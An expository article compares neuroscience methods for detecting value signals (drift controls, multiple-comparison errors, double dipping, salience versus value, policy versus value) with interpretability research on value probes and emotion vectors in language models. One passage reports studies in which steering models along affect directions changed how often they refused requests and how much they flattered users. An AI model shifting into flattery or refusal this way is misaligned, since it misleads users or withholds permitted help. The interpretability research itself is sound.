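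In the real recordings, three of the tests found more action-value neurons than chance would produce in every rat brain area studied except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation gave lower shares, but they were still above chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Shin and colleagues plot these shares without listing the percentages, and claim only that they exceed 5%.

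They also argue that session permutation is too strict for their experiment. The better arm always switched sides at the end of a block, and the blocks were of similar length. The values in any two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together or in exactly opposite directions. A neuron that really followed its own session's values would also match those of many other sessions, so the test would reject it.

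According to the reviews published with the paper, its simulated neurons matched the real ones only in how closely each trial resembled the one before, but real drift also extends over much longer periods. Shin and colleagues replied that they had tried to reproduce the longer drift and failed, probably because it happens on many timescales at once. This problem affects the two Fourier tests less, because they take the drift from each real neuron. However, a reviewer's simulations showed that they give slightly wrong results when a series ends at a very different level from where it began. Harris found that the pseudosession method performed best in simulations.

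More recent evidence also suggests that drift isn't the whole explanation. Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, recorded 5,109 neurons in mice that turned a wheel left or right to receive direct stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons as a reward. They compared each neuron with null distributions that preserved the drift in the data, and 20.2% of the striatal neurons still encoded action values. The share was 27.3% in the middle part of the upper striatum and 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens, the lowest of the four subregions. The recordings in which the share fell to 3.6% in 2018 came from the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

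Drift therefore can't account for all the apparent action-value signals in the striatum. The early counts are less secure. For example, the 30% to 39% from the monkeys' handle task came from a kind of analysis that drifting neurons often pass, so somebody would need to reanalyse those recordings before relying on the number. Many of these neurons could also still encode the policy rather than the values. Models with and without action values fitted the mice's choices about equally well.

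### Choosing the evidence after seeing it

Researchers can also produce a false match by running many tests and reporting the best result. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and gave it the task of judging their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, the standard analysis of the time flagged some voxels as responding to the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of tests. In a scan with 50,000 voxels, about 50 will pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance.

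A related error, called double dipping, is using the same data to make a selection and to measure an effect. Also in 2009, Vul, Harris, Winkielman and Pashler criticised studies that reported very high correlations between brain activity and personality traits. According to *What Are "Voodoo Correlations"?*, some were as high as 0.85 or 0.90. Many of the studies had first picked out the voxels that correlated strongly with the trait, then reported the correlation for those same voxels.

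Suppose a researcher scans 16 people and keeps every voxel that correlates with a trait at p < 0.001. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 to pass. If none of the 50,000 voxels is related to the trait, about 50 will pass anyway, and their average correlation will be above 0.74. Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of these voxels, but the correlations reported for any that remained would still be inflated. To avoid this, the researcher has to select voxels on one set of data and measure their correlations on another. The paper that made this criticism drew unusual attention for one on methods, with coverage in *Nature*, *Newsweek* and *Scientific American* (Neuroskeptic, 2009, *"Voodoo Correlations" in fMRI*).

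Both errors are easy to make with a language model, because there are so many places to look for a value signal. A researcher might train a probe at five token positions in each of 60 layers, then report the best of the 300 results. If unseen data was used to pick the best probe, the final figure should come from a third set of examples, used neither to train the probes nor to choose among them. Similarly, a researcher who identifies value neurons using one set of problems should use a different set to measure the effect of removing them.

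### Tokens are not independent samples

A language model's activations drift over the course of a text, much as neurons' firing rates drift over a recording session. As the model solves a mathematics problem, the residual stream carries information about the topic, the stage of the solution and the distance from the start, all of which change slowly. State value also changes slowly, because most tokens barely affect the chance of reaching the right answer. A solution of 500 tokens therefore provides 500 pairs of activations and values, but perhaps only a handful of independent ones. Since the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, some are bound to correlate with value by chance.

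Xu and colleagues' training method adds to this concern because it rewards agreement between successive predictions, which makes neighbouring values even more alike. The number of separate solutions is a better guide to the strength of such evidence than the number of tokens.

Drift threatens Gilg and colleagues' preference vector less, because their tasks are separate texts. It matters more for Jiang and colleagues' value axis, which comes from subtracting earlier tokens from later ones. That axis could partly encode position in the text unless a control rules this out.

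The comparison with other sessions translates almost directly to language models. The counterpart of a session is a rollout, one complete text that the model generates from a prompt. For each token of rollout i, the researcher has the activations h_i and an estimate of the state value V_i. The test then has three steps:

1. Compute a statistic T that measures how well the activations match the rollout's own values, such as the correlation between one neuron and V_i.
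2. Compute the same statistic with the values from each of M other rollouts, lined up token by token.
3. Count how often another rollout's values match at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,j : |T(h_i, V_j)| \ge |T(h_i, V_i)|\,\}}{1 + M}$$

With 19 other rollouts, the smallest possible p is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. The researcher can then combine the results from many rollouts.

The choice of comparison rollouts affects what a positive result means. If they come from other prompts, a neuron can pass the test by detecting that a question is easy, because easy questions have high values throughout. Using rollouts from the same prompt rules this out because the question is identical, so a neuron can pass only by tracking how well the particular solution is going.

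Rollouts from the same prompt also avoid a problem neuroscientists face. According to an article in The Transmitter, the pseudosession method works only for variables that were generated at random, such as the order of blocks. For an animal's spontaneous behaviour, researchers have to swap whole sessions instead. A language model's text is sampled at random, so a researcher can generate as many new rollouts as needed from exactly the same process, without modelling the behaviour.

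The test can still be too strict, for the reason Shin and colleagues gave. If the value nearly always rises towards the end of a solution, all the rollouts will resemble one another, and a real value neuron might fail the test. A researcher who wants to show that a neuron tracks more than progress through the text has to accept this risk.

### Probes that can learn anything

A probe can also score well by doing the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way of checking for this. At the time, researchers often trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from a network's activations. A probe might succeed simply by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, to borrow an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). In a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary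 a random tag, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks, though both predicted parts of speech about equally well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

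The method's weakness is its assumption that a network can't contain any information about random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Activations that identify the word contain everything needed to look up its tag, so a high score on the control task isn't entirely due to the probe. One of the paper's probes predicted random tags with 74% accuracy, only about 20 percentage points below its score on the real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

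Value is a number and not a category, so a value probe needs a different version. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used one for probes that predict continuous quantities. The researchers shuffled the target numbers among the examples, retrained the probe and repeated this ten times. They then calculated

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

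A probe with an error of 0.05 on the real values and 0.20 on the shuffled ones has an error reduction of 0.75.

However, this control would be far too easy to pass if researchers shuffled the values of individual tokens. That would destroy the values' drift, so a probe that had learned only to follow slow changes in the text would do much better on the real values than on the shuffled ones. Researchers should move the values of a whole rollout together, as in the comparison with other rollouts.

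*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when the researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. In one control, the researchers give all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only from position. In another, they shuffle the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels.

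The researchers scored the probes by how often they ranked a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 main probes scored higher than matching probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The main probes therefore detect more than position.

### Networks that have learned nothing

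The AI equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights, which can't have learned anything about the task because it hasn't been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several popular methods that produce plausible explanations even of such networks. In one demonstration, the researchers put 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model. Some of its activity correlated with whether the reviews were positive or negative. A correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations, but a probe trained on the same network also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

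The paper therefore proposes a stricter test than comparison with guessing. The researcher trains the same probe on many randomly initialised copies of the network and counts how many do as well as the trained network. The formula for p is the same as in the comparison with other rollouts, with random networks in place of rollouts.

The researchers ran this test with 100 random copies on three well-known kinds of result. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The third kind of result used a linear probe to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. In the small language model Pythia-160M, the probe accounted for about 45% of the variance using only the model's representation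 of the words before any layer had processed them. This fell to about 38% after random layers processed the words. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

A probe scores well on a random network because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. Different words still produce different activations, and the probe can learn which words go with which answer. The trained network may contain the information, but the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that training put it there. The relevant measure is how much more accurate a probe is on the trained network than on the random one.

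For state value, a probe trained on a network with random weights would show how much can be predicted from the wording of a problem and the text of a half-finished solution. Such a network has no learned estimate of success, so if the probe predicted success almost as well as one trained on the real model, both would probably be detecting something like the difficulty of the question. The random network's activations also drift, because it processes the same text in the same order.

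Xu and colleagues claim that the value information is in less than 1% of the positions in the residual stream, and testing a claim about location requires another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a random rotation of the residual stream as one alternative to random weights. The rotation mixes the positions but keeps all the information. A researcher could rotate the activations, train a new probe and again discard the least important positions. If 1% of the rotated positions predicted value just as well, the original neurons would not be special, and the result would show only that a probe can predict value from few inputs.

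## Is the signal value, or how much the event matters?

A neuron or a probe can pass every test for drift and chance matches and still track something other than value. It may track salience, which is how much an event matters or draws attention, whether the event is good or bad. A monkey values a large drink more than a small one, but it also looks at the large drink sooner, works harder for it and gets more excited. Neural activity that reflects any of these effects will rise with value.

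### Why rewards alone can't separate them

The simplest measure of salience is the absolute size of an outcome's value, |V|. If an experiment offers outcomes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the values and their absolute sizes are identical, so they correlate perfectly and no analysis can show which of them a neuron follows. If the outcomes are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, the absolute sizes are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and the correlation is zero. Adding one small loss to a set of gains isn't enough to separate the two measures, since outcomes worth −1, 1, 2 and 3 still give a correlation of 0.87.

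The exchange-rate test for juices doesn't solve this problem, because if a monkey values one drop of one juice as much as three drops of another, it probably also finds the two amounts about equally exciting.

With both gains and losses, a researcher can put value and salience into one regression:

$$\text{activity} = b_V V + b_S |V| + \text{noise}$$

Each extra unit of reward then changes the activity by b_V + b_S, and each extra unit of penalty changes it by b_S − b_V. Suppose a neuron fires 3 more spikes per second for each unit of reward and 1 more for each unit of penalty. Then b_V is 1 and b_S is 2, so the neuron's activity depends more on salience than on value.

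The regression can mislead when a neuron responds only to gains:

| Outcome | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response that follows value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Response that follows salience | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Response to gains only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is exactly half the sum of the other two, so the regression would give b_V = b_S = 0.5 and the neuron would appear to follow both. Researchers therefore need to look at the response to each outcome as well as the two coefficients.

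### The first parietal experiments

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), towards the back of the brain, helps direct attention and eye movements. Each of its neurons responds mainly to one part of the visual field. Platt and Glimcher (1999), in *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, recorded from this area while a monkey looked at a central light with another light on either side, one of them in the part of the visual field the recorded neuron responded to. The central light then turned red or green to show which of the two outer lights the monkey had to look at to earn juice. The amount of juice for looking at each light stayed the same for about 100 trials.

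One neuron fired more when a movement towards its part of the visual field earned 0.26 ml of juice than when it earned 0.09 ml. In 62.5% of 40 neurons, firing varied with the expected juice at some point in the trial, mostly before the monkey knew which way to look. In another experiment, the monkeys chose freely, and Platt and Glimcher estimated the value of each movement from how much juice it had earned over the previous ten trials. Firing varied with this estimate in 56% of 36 neurons.

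Platt and Glimcher thought attention was unlikely to explain the results, for two reasons. In their earlier work, LIP neurons had not responded differently to a distracting light when it became relevant to the task. In the free-choice experiment, firing also varied with value before the two side lights came on, when the central light was the only thing to look at. But the side lights always appeared in the same two places during a recording, so a monkey could have attended to the dark spot where it expected the better offer.

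Both experiments used only rewards. *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain* (Leathers, 2015) cites John Maunsell's 2004 warning that researchers might be mistaking attention signals in LIP for value signals, or value signals for attention signals.

### Adding a penalty

In the same year, Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson published an experiment that separated value from motivation by threatening monkeys with penalties. Two cues at the start of each trial indicated how much juice the monkey would get for a correct eye movement and how long a time-out it would face for a mistake, according to *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues, 2014), a review that Roesch co-wrote.

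| Condition | Juice for success | Time-out for failure | Orbitofrontal firing | Premotor firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 3 drops | 1 second | Highest | High |
| Neutral | 1 drop | 1 second | Middle | Low |
| Large penalty | 1 drop | 8 seconds | Lowest | High |

The monkeys' behaviour confirmed that the threat of a long time-out had the intended effects: it made the trial worse for them and motivated them more. When they could choose, they avoided the long time-out more than the short one. They also responded faster and made fewer errors under the threat of a long time-out than in the neutral condition, as they did for a large reward.

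On average, the 176 orbitofrontal neurons followed value, while the 135 neurons in premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, followed motivation. Leathers notes that Roesch and Olson found the same kind of correlation with reward in some muscles, which don't make economic decisions.

The averages could still hide individual orbitofrontal neurons that respond to salience. O'Neill and Schultz looked for such neurons in *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2015). They showed monkeys some cues that signalled gambles with the same average payout but different spreads, and others that signalled guaranteed rewards of different sizes. The monkeys preferred the riskier gambles and responded to them faster, so O'Neill and Schultz reasoned that risk and reward size both raised salience and that a salience neuron should respond to both. Of 126 neurons, 42 varied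 with reward size, 16 with risk and only 7 with both.

But the same reasoning would count against subjective value. If the monkeys preferred riskier gambles, those gambles were worth more to them, and a neuron tracking subjective value should also have responded to both. The experiment shows that most of these neurons don't respond to everything that attracts a monkey, but it can't separate value from salience as directly as an experiment with penalties can.

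### Parietal neurons and penalties

Leathers and Olson applied the penalty method to LIP in 2012. A monkey saw one picture on each side of the screen and later looked towards the side it wanted. Each picture predicted a large or small reward or a large or small penalty. For one monkey, the rewards were 0.18 and 0.06 ml of water, and the penalties were having to stare at a flashing picture for eight seconds or one second. Both monkeys chose by value, taking the larger reward over the smaller one and the smaller penalty over the larger one.

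The 67 LIP neurons followed a different order, firing more for a picture that predicted a large reward than for one that predicted a small reward, and also more for a large penalty than for a small one. A neuron that tracked the value of looking at a location should have fired least for the large penalty. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look Here!* (2012) compares the pictures to a $20 bill and a snake on the pavement, both of which draw a walker's attention. In the same task, neurons in the amygdala fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as value neurons would. However, a preliminary report on one of the monkeys described the penalty signals as weak and inconsistent.

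Leathers then tested salience without using penalties. Pictures that look different can come to attract attention after many pairings with different rewards. If two pictures look almost the same, neither can attract attention at a glance, but a monkey that looks carefully can still choose the better one. When monkeys chose between such pictures, LIP neurons did not respond to reward early in the decision and responded only weakly later. The number of individual neurons whose activity varied with reward was no higher than chance. Amygdala neurons responded to reward earlier and more strongly.

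In a 2013 comment, William Newsome and colleagues, including Platt and Glimcher, objected that Leathers and Olson had drawn too broad a conclusion. The main result came from a short period at the start of each trial, so it couldn't show what the neurons encoded later. The critics also said that the later activity lacked features that many laboratories had found in LIP. Leathers and Olson published a reply, and Leathers's dissertation limits the claim to the early part of the decision. Even this narrower claim matters for the 1999 findings, because the effects of expected juice were strongest early in the trial.

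Experiments that temporarily silence LIP also suggest that choosing by value doesn't depend on it. Leathers describes one in which monkeys responded less often and more slowly to targets on the affected side, but the size of the effect did not depend on the reward. LIP's function remains unsettled. *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* describes separate lines of research on salience and reward in LIP, and evidence that different parts of it do different things.

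### Disliked foods, shocks and money

In *Dissociating Valuation and Saliency Signals during Decision-Making*, Litt, Plassmann and colleagues (2011) made the same separation in human brain scans by using foods that ranged from disliked to liked. A strongly disliked food has low value but high salience, meaning that it matters more to the decision than a food the person feels neutral about. Activity followed only value in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, only salience in the insula, and both in the ventral striatum.

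In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation*, Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017) scanned 18 people as they saw cues for four kinds of outcome: winning money, losing money, seeing a pleasant face and receiving an electric shock on the ankle. Each kind had four levels, such as wins of $1, $5, $20 or $100. Participants received the outcome on a third of the trials and rated each cue's pleasantness from 1 to 9.

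The rating served as the value, and its squared distance from the neutral point of 5 served as the salience:

$$\text{salience} = (\text{rating} - 5)^2$$

Cues rated 1 and 9 both have a salience of 16, while a cue rated 6 has a salience of 1. A region that follows value should respond more strongly as the rating rises, and one that follows salience should show a U-shaped curve.

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with value (p = 0.022) and showed no significant effect of salience (p = 0.29). Activity in the ventral striatum tracked both. A whole-brain search found value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides and U-shaped responses in the anterior insula and parts of the striatum. These results fit the meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues, who had suspected that the anterior insula responds to how extreme an outcome is.

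"Value only" overstates the evidence for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. A study of 18 people could easily miss a modest effect of salience, and finding a significant effect of value but not of salience doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The studies also disagree about the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a nearby midline region, where Litt and colleagues found value signals and Zhang and colleagues found mainly salience signals. Still, the 2017 study used participants' own ratings and four very different outcomes, so a simple response to money or to pain can't explain its value signals.

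### When a region follows both

A scanner averages over so many cells that different signals from two groups of neurons can look like one mixed signal. Bissonette and colleagues describe an experiment on rats that found something like this in the ventral striatum. One smell signaled a large reward, another a small reward, and a third a small reward but a bitter drink of quinine if the rat made a mistake. The rats responded faster and more accurately to the first and third smells than to the second, so the threat of quinine raised motivation.

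Neurons that fired more at both the smell and the reward mostly tracked value, firing least for the threat of quinine. Neurons that fired more at the smell but less at the reward tracked motivation, firing more for the large reward and the threat than for the small reward. The ventral striatum as a whole therefore appears to carry both signals.

*Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals* (Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2009) reports a similar division among dopamine neurons. The researchers taught monkeys that some pictures predicted juice and others predicted an unpleasant puff of air to the face. Some dopamine neurons fired more for pictures that predicted juice and less for those that predicted an air puff, as a value signal would. Others fired more for both, as a salience signal would, so testing with juice alone would not have distinguished the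 two types. The two types were also concentrated in different parts of the midbrain.

### Attention and the larger reward

Salience also raises the question of whether orbitofrontal neurons represent the value of whatever the animal is attending to. Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022) tested this in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation* by giving monkeys a reason to attend to the less rewarding of two pictures. Each picture was associated with a different amount of juice. The monkeys had to detect a small change in the brightness of one picture, and a cue indicated which one was likely to change. A correct response earned the amount associated with one of the two pictures, chosen at random, so attending to the better picture brought no extra juice.

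The monkeys detected changes better in the picture where they expected them, and neurons in another part of the frontal lobe tracked where the monkeys were attending. But in the orbitofrontal cortex, 126 of 349 neurons varied with value, and most of their activity reflected the picture with the larger reward, regardless of which picture the monkey was attending to. This makes it less likely that shifts of attention fully explain the value signals in this region.

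*Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex* reports an earlier experiment that found a larger effect of attention. When a visual disturbance drew attention to one of two cues, the responses of 43 of 110 value-selective neurons changed. In 40 of those neurons, the response became more like the response to that cue alone.

Zhang, Xie and Yang call the picture with the larger reward the "salient" one. Since they used no penalties, they can't say whether the neurons responded mainly to that picture because it was better or because it mattered more. The neurons don't seem to have tracked the expected amount of juice, either. When the pictures were worth one and five drops, the average reward for a correct response was three drops, but the neurons responded mainly to the five-drop picture.

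### Valence and arousal in a language model

Research on emotion in language models partly parallels these experiments, because emotions differ in both valence (how positive or negative they are), which resembles value, and arousal (how intense they are), which resembles salience. Rage and gloom, for example, are both negative, but rage has much higher arousal.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They computed an "emotion vector" for each word by averaging the model's activations over that word's stories and subtracting the average across emotions. To reduce the influence of other features of the text, they also removed the main directions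 in which activations varied on emotionally neutral texts.

Next, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in a study, positions along the first component correlated with the ratings of valence at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with the ratings of arousal at 0.66. The two components accounted for 26% and 15% of the variation among the vectors, so most of the variation was along other directions.

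Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this structure surprising, since even a simple model of word meanings might show it. Their results on the model's stated preferences are more relevant to value. They had the model choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, then used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, a chess rating in which beating a stronger opponent counts for more. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with how active the "blissful" vector was while the model read about it, and at −0.74 with the activation of the "hostile" vector. Steering with "blissful" on the words that described an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

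These vectors therefore affect the model's choices, but this doesn't make the first component a value signal. The researchers derived the vectors from characters in stories, and the same vectors apply to the user, the assistant and fictional people. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) also points out that the researchers steered only with individual emotions, never along the valence component. In one safety test, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" changed the model's behaviour in the same direction, so valence alone can't explain the effect.

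Arousal can also affect behaviour. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar arrangement of valence and arousal in other models. It also describes an experiment in which steering Llama and Qwen models along an arousal direction changed how often they refused requests and how much they flattered users. If a supposed value direction also contains some arousal, steering with it could change behaviour through the arousal.

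### Right and wrong answers

Research on state value in language models mostly lacks this contrast between good and bad. Xu and colleagues define state value as the chance of a correct answer, which is never negative, so it always equals its magnitude. Their "value neurons" could track how much is at stake and still pass the same tests.

Scoring wrong answers as −1 instead of 0 would not separate value from importance if right and wrong were still the only two outcomes. Both would have an absolute size of 1, so the researcher couldn't measure the effect of an outcome's size. Jiang and colleagues' value axis has a related weakness, because meeting the hidden criterion is both good and important. To separate the two, they would also need moments when something equally important goes wrong.

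Gilg and colleagues' preference vector has less of this problem if the tasks include some that the model actively avoids. A pure salience signal would be high for the most disliked tasks as well as the most liked ones, so it would predict choices poorly across the whole range. But utilities inferred from choices have no natural zero, so a researcher can't tell whether the least preferred tasks are bad or only less good, and can't calculate salience as a distance from neutral. Williams describes a study by Ren and colleagues that estimated such a zero point for models' preferences.

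### A test with matched gains and losses

Researchers could score the mathematics problems of Xu and colleagues in two ways. In gain problems, a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one earns nothing. In loss problems, a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point.

| Chance of a correct answer | Value in a gain problem | Salience in a gain problem | Value in a loss problem | Salience in a loss problem |
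|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |

The researchers would train a probe only on gain problems, then apply it unchanged to loss problems. As the chance of a correct answer rises, a value probe's output should rise in both kinds of problem, while a salience probe's output should rise in gain problems and fall in loss problems. The output of a probe that tracks only the chance of success would also rise in both, but it would be the same for a gain problem and a loss problem with equal chances, even though the value is a full point lower in the loss problem.

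The points have to matter to the model, and mentioning them in the prompt doesn't guarantee that. Roesch and Olson checked that their monkeys avoided large penalties and worked harder when threatened with them. Researchers can similarly check whether the model chooses gain problems over loss problems and turns down larger losses more often than smaller ones. Alternatively, they can train the model with real rewards and penalties. In an experiment Williams describes, Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way to move through a maze described in text, where one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty.

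A gain and a loss of the same number of points may not be equally important, either. If a model weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, outcomes of −2, −1, 1 and 2 points have values of −4, −2, 1 and 2. The correlation between value and salience is then −0.79, whereas it would be zero if gains and losses had equal weight. Researchers should therefore first estimate the values from the model's choices, then match gains and losses on that scale. They should also use arbitrary symbols for the outcomes and swap their meanings in half of the runs, because words such as "win" and "lose" differ in many ways besides value.

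The choice of baseline can also hide salience. Han and colleagues computed a reward vector by averaging the activations for paths that ended in a reward and subtracting the average for all other paths. They computed a penalty vector in the same way, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. The method itself produces part of this opposition, because each vector's baseline includes the other outcome, so the result is weaker evidence for a single scale from bad to good than it appears.

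Suppose rewards, penalties and neutral endings are equally common, and the network represents value and salience equally strongly, in perpendicular directions. If we subtract the neutral ending's vector from the reward and penalty vectors, the two results are also perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0. If we instead subtract the average of the other two endings from each, their similarity is −0.8, where −1 means exactly opposite. Subtracting only the neutral ending would leave the salience component visible.

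## Is the signal value, or the coming choice, or confidence of success?

A signal that rises with gains and falls with losses must track something other than salience, but not necessarily value. Agents usually choose what is best for them, so the signal could instead reflect the policy, meaning how likely the agent is to pick an option. It could also reflect confidence, the agent's estimate of how likely its choice or answer is to be right.

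### An agent with no action values

An agent can learn to choose well without working out what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give the example of four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The agent learns with an actor-critic algorithm, which has two parts. The critic estimates the state value V, here the average number of drops the agent earns with its current policy. The actor keeps a weight for each action, and an action with a higher weight is more likely. In a simple version, each choice produces a prediction error, and the actor adjusts the weight of the action it has just taken:

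$$\delta = r - V, \qquad w_a \leftarrow w_a + \alpha\,\delta$$

While the agent picks at random, V is 2.25. The first action then produces an error of −1.25, the second −0.25, and the third and fourth +0.75 each. The agent takes the last two more and more often, so V rises towards 3 and their errors shrink to zero. If the agent happens to take one of these two more often early on, that action gains weight faster, and its lead can grow until the agent always takes it.

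Hayden and Niv note that the weights for four actions, which earn one, two, three and three drops of juice, can end up at 0, 0, 1 and 0. With these weights the agent earns as much juice as possible, but they aren't action values, because the actions that earn one and two drops have the same weight and the two that earn three have different weights. The critic has a value only for the situation as a whole. If the striatum and the structures around it learn this way, as some theories propose, no neuron there needs to encode an action value.

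### Policy neurons that look like value neurons

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein measured how easily a researcher could be fooled by such an agent. Drift in firing rates, which can create false matches with value, was only the first of two problems they raised in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*. For the second, they simulated a learner with a single number, W, that sets the probability of choosing action 1:

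$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-W}}, \qquad \Delta W = \alpha\,(2R-1)\,(a-P(1))$$

R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2, and α is 0.17. When the two actions are equally likely, a rewarded choice of action 1 raises W by 0.085 and an unrewarded one lowers it by the same amount. This learner took 228 trials on average to finish the four blocks of the simulated task, compared with 174 for the learner that used action values.

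The researchers then simulated neurons whose firing followed P(1) and analysed them as an experimenter would, by fitting a value-learning model to the choices. The fit produced a series of "action values" even though the learner had none. As in the drift simulations, a neuron counted as an action-value neuron if exactly one of its two coefficients was significant. By this rule, 38% of the policy neurons qualified, compared with the 9.5% expected by chance.

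The error arises because the counting rule treats a correlation that fails to reach significance as if it were zero. A policy neuron should correlate with both action values, positively with one and negatively with the other. But spike counts are noisy, and each coefficient was significant in only about a third of the neurons. Both were significant in 14% of neurons, and exactly one in 38%. Samejima and colleagues relied on the same step in the monkeys' handle task. They inferred that a neuron followed the value of turning left partly because they found no reliable difference when only the value of turning right changed.

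Many studies try to avoid this problem by adding the animal's choice to the regression. In the simulation, this lowered the share of false action-value neurons only from 38% to 36%. Counting only neurons whose firing did not vary significantly with choice still left 24%. Choice is a poor substitute for policy because an agent with a 70% probability of going left and one with a 95% probability will both usually go left.

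Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's remedy uses the sum and the difference of the two reward probabilities:

| Reward probabilities (action 1, action 2) | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 50% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 90%, 50% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50%, 90% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 50%, 10% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated here because their covariance equals the variance of the first probability minus that of the second, and the two variances are equal. A policy neuron should correlate only with the difference, and a neuron that tracks how rewarding the situation is overall should correlate only with the sum. An action-value neuron should correlate with both, since the value of action 1 is half the sum plus half the difference.

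The experimenter has to run this test after learning has settled and on randomly mixed trials, which also keep drift from affecting the result. In simulations, 32% of action-value neurons passed, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of drifting neurons. An experiment therefore supports action values only if more than 5% of the recorded neurons pass.

Even then, the result depends on how researchers define an action value. A neuron that follows the value of action 1 minus half the value of action 2 would also be related to both the sum and the difference of the two values, and researchers would have to decide in advance whether it counts. Other neurons might follow the ratio of the two values, or the probability that an action is the best one. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein accept that no analysis can rule out every alternative.

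### Does the brain compute value by default?

Agents like these lead Hayden and Niv to doubt, more broadly, that the brain usually computes value. By value they mean a single number for what an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on the alternatives. They accept that the brain may compute such numbers when it needs to.

Part of their case comes from economics and psychology. The economist Milton Friedman compared decision-makers to a skilled billiards player, who plays as if using geometry but doesn't need to know any. People might likewise choose as if they were comparing values, without actually doing so. According to the priority heuristic, a person compares the options on one attribute, stops if that decides the choice, and otherwise moves on to the next. This procedure reproduces many known patterns in risky choice, including some circular preferences,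 without assigning a value to anything.

A procedure that chooses without computing each option's value can still produce signals that correlate with value. When a swarm of honeybees needs a new home, each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features of a site, estimates even those poorly, and then signals to other bees how good the site seemed. These signals correlate weakly with the site's overall quality, but the swarm chooses whichever site first attracts enough supporters. A researcher who recorded only the signals might wrongly conclude that the swarm had computed the value of each site.

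Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse, as neurons that encode preference would.

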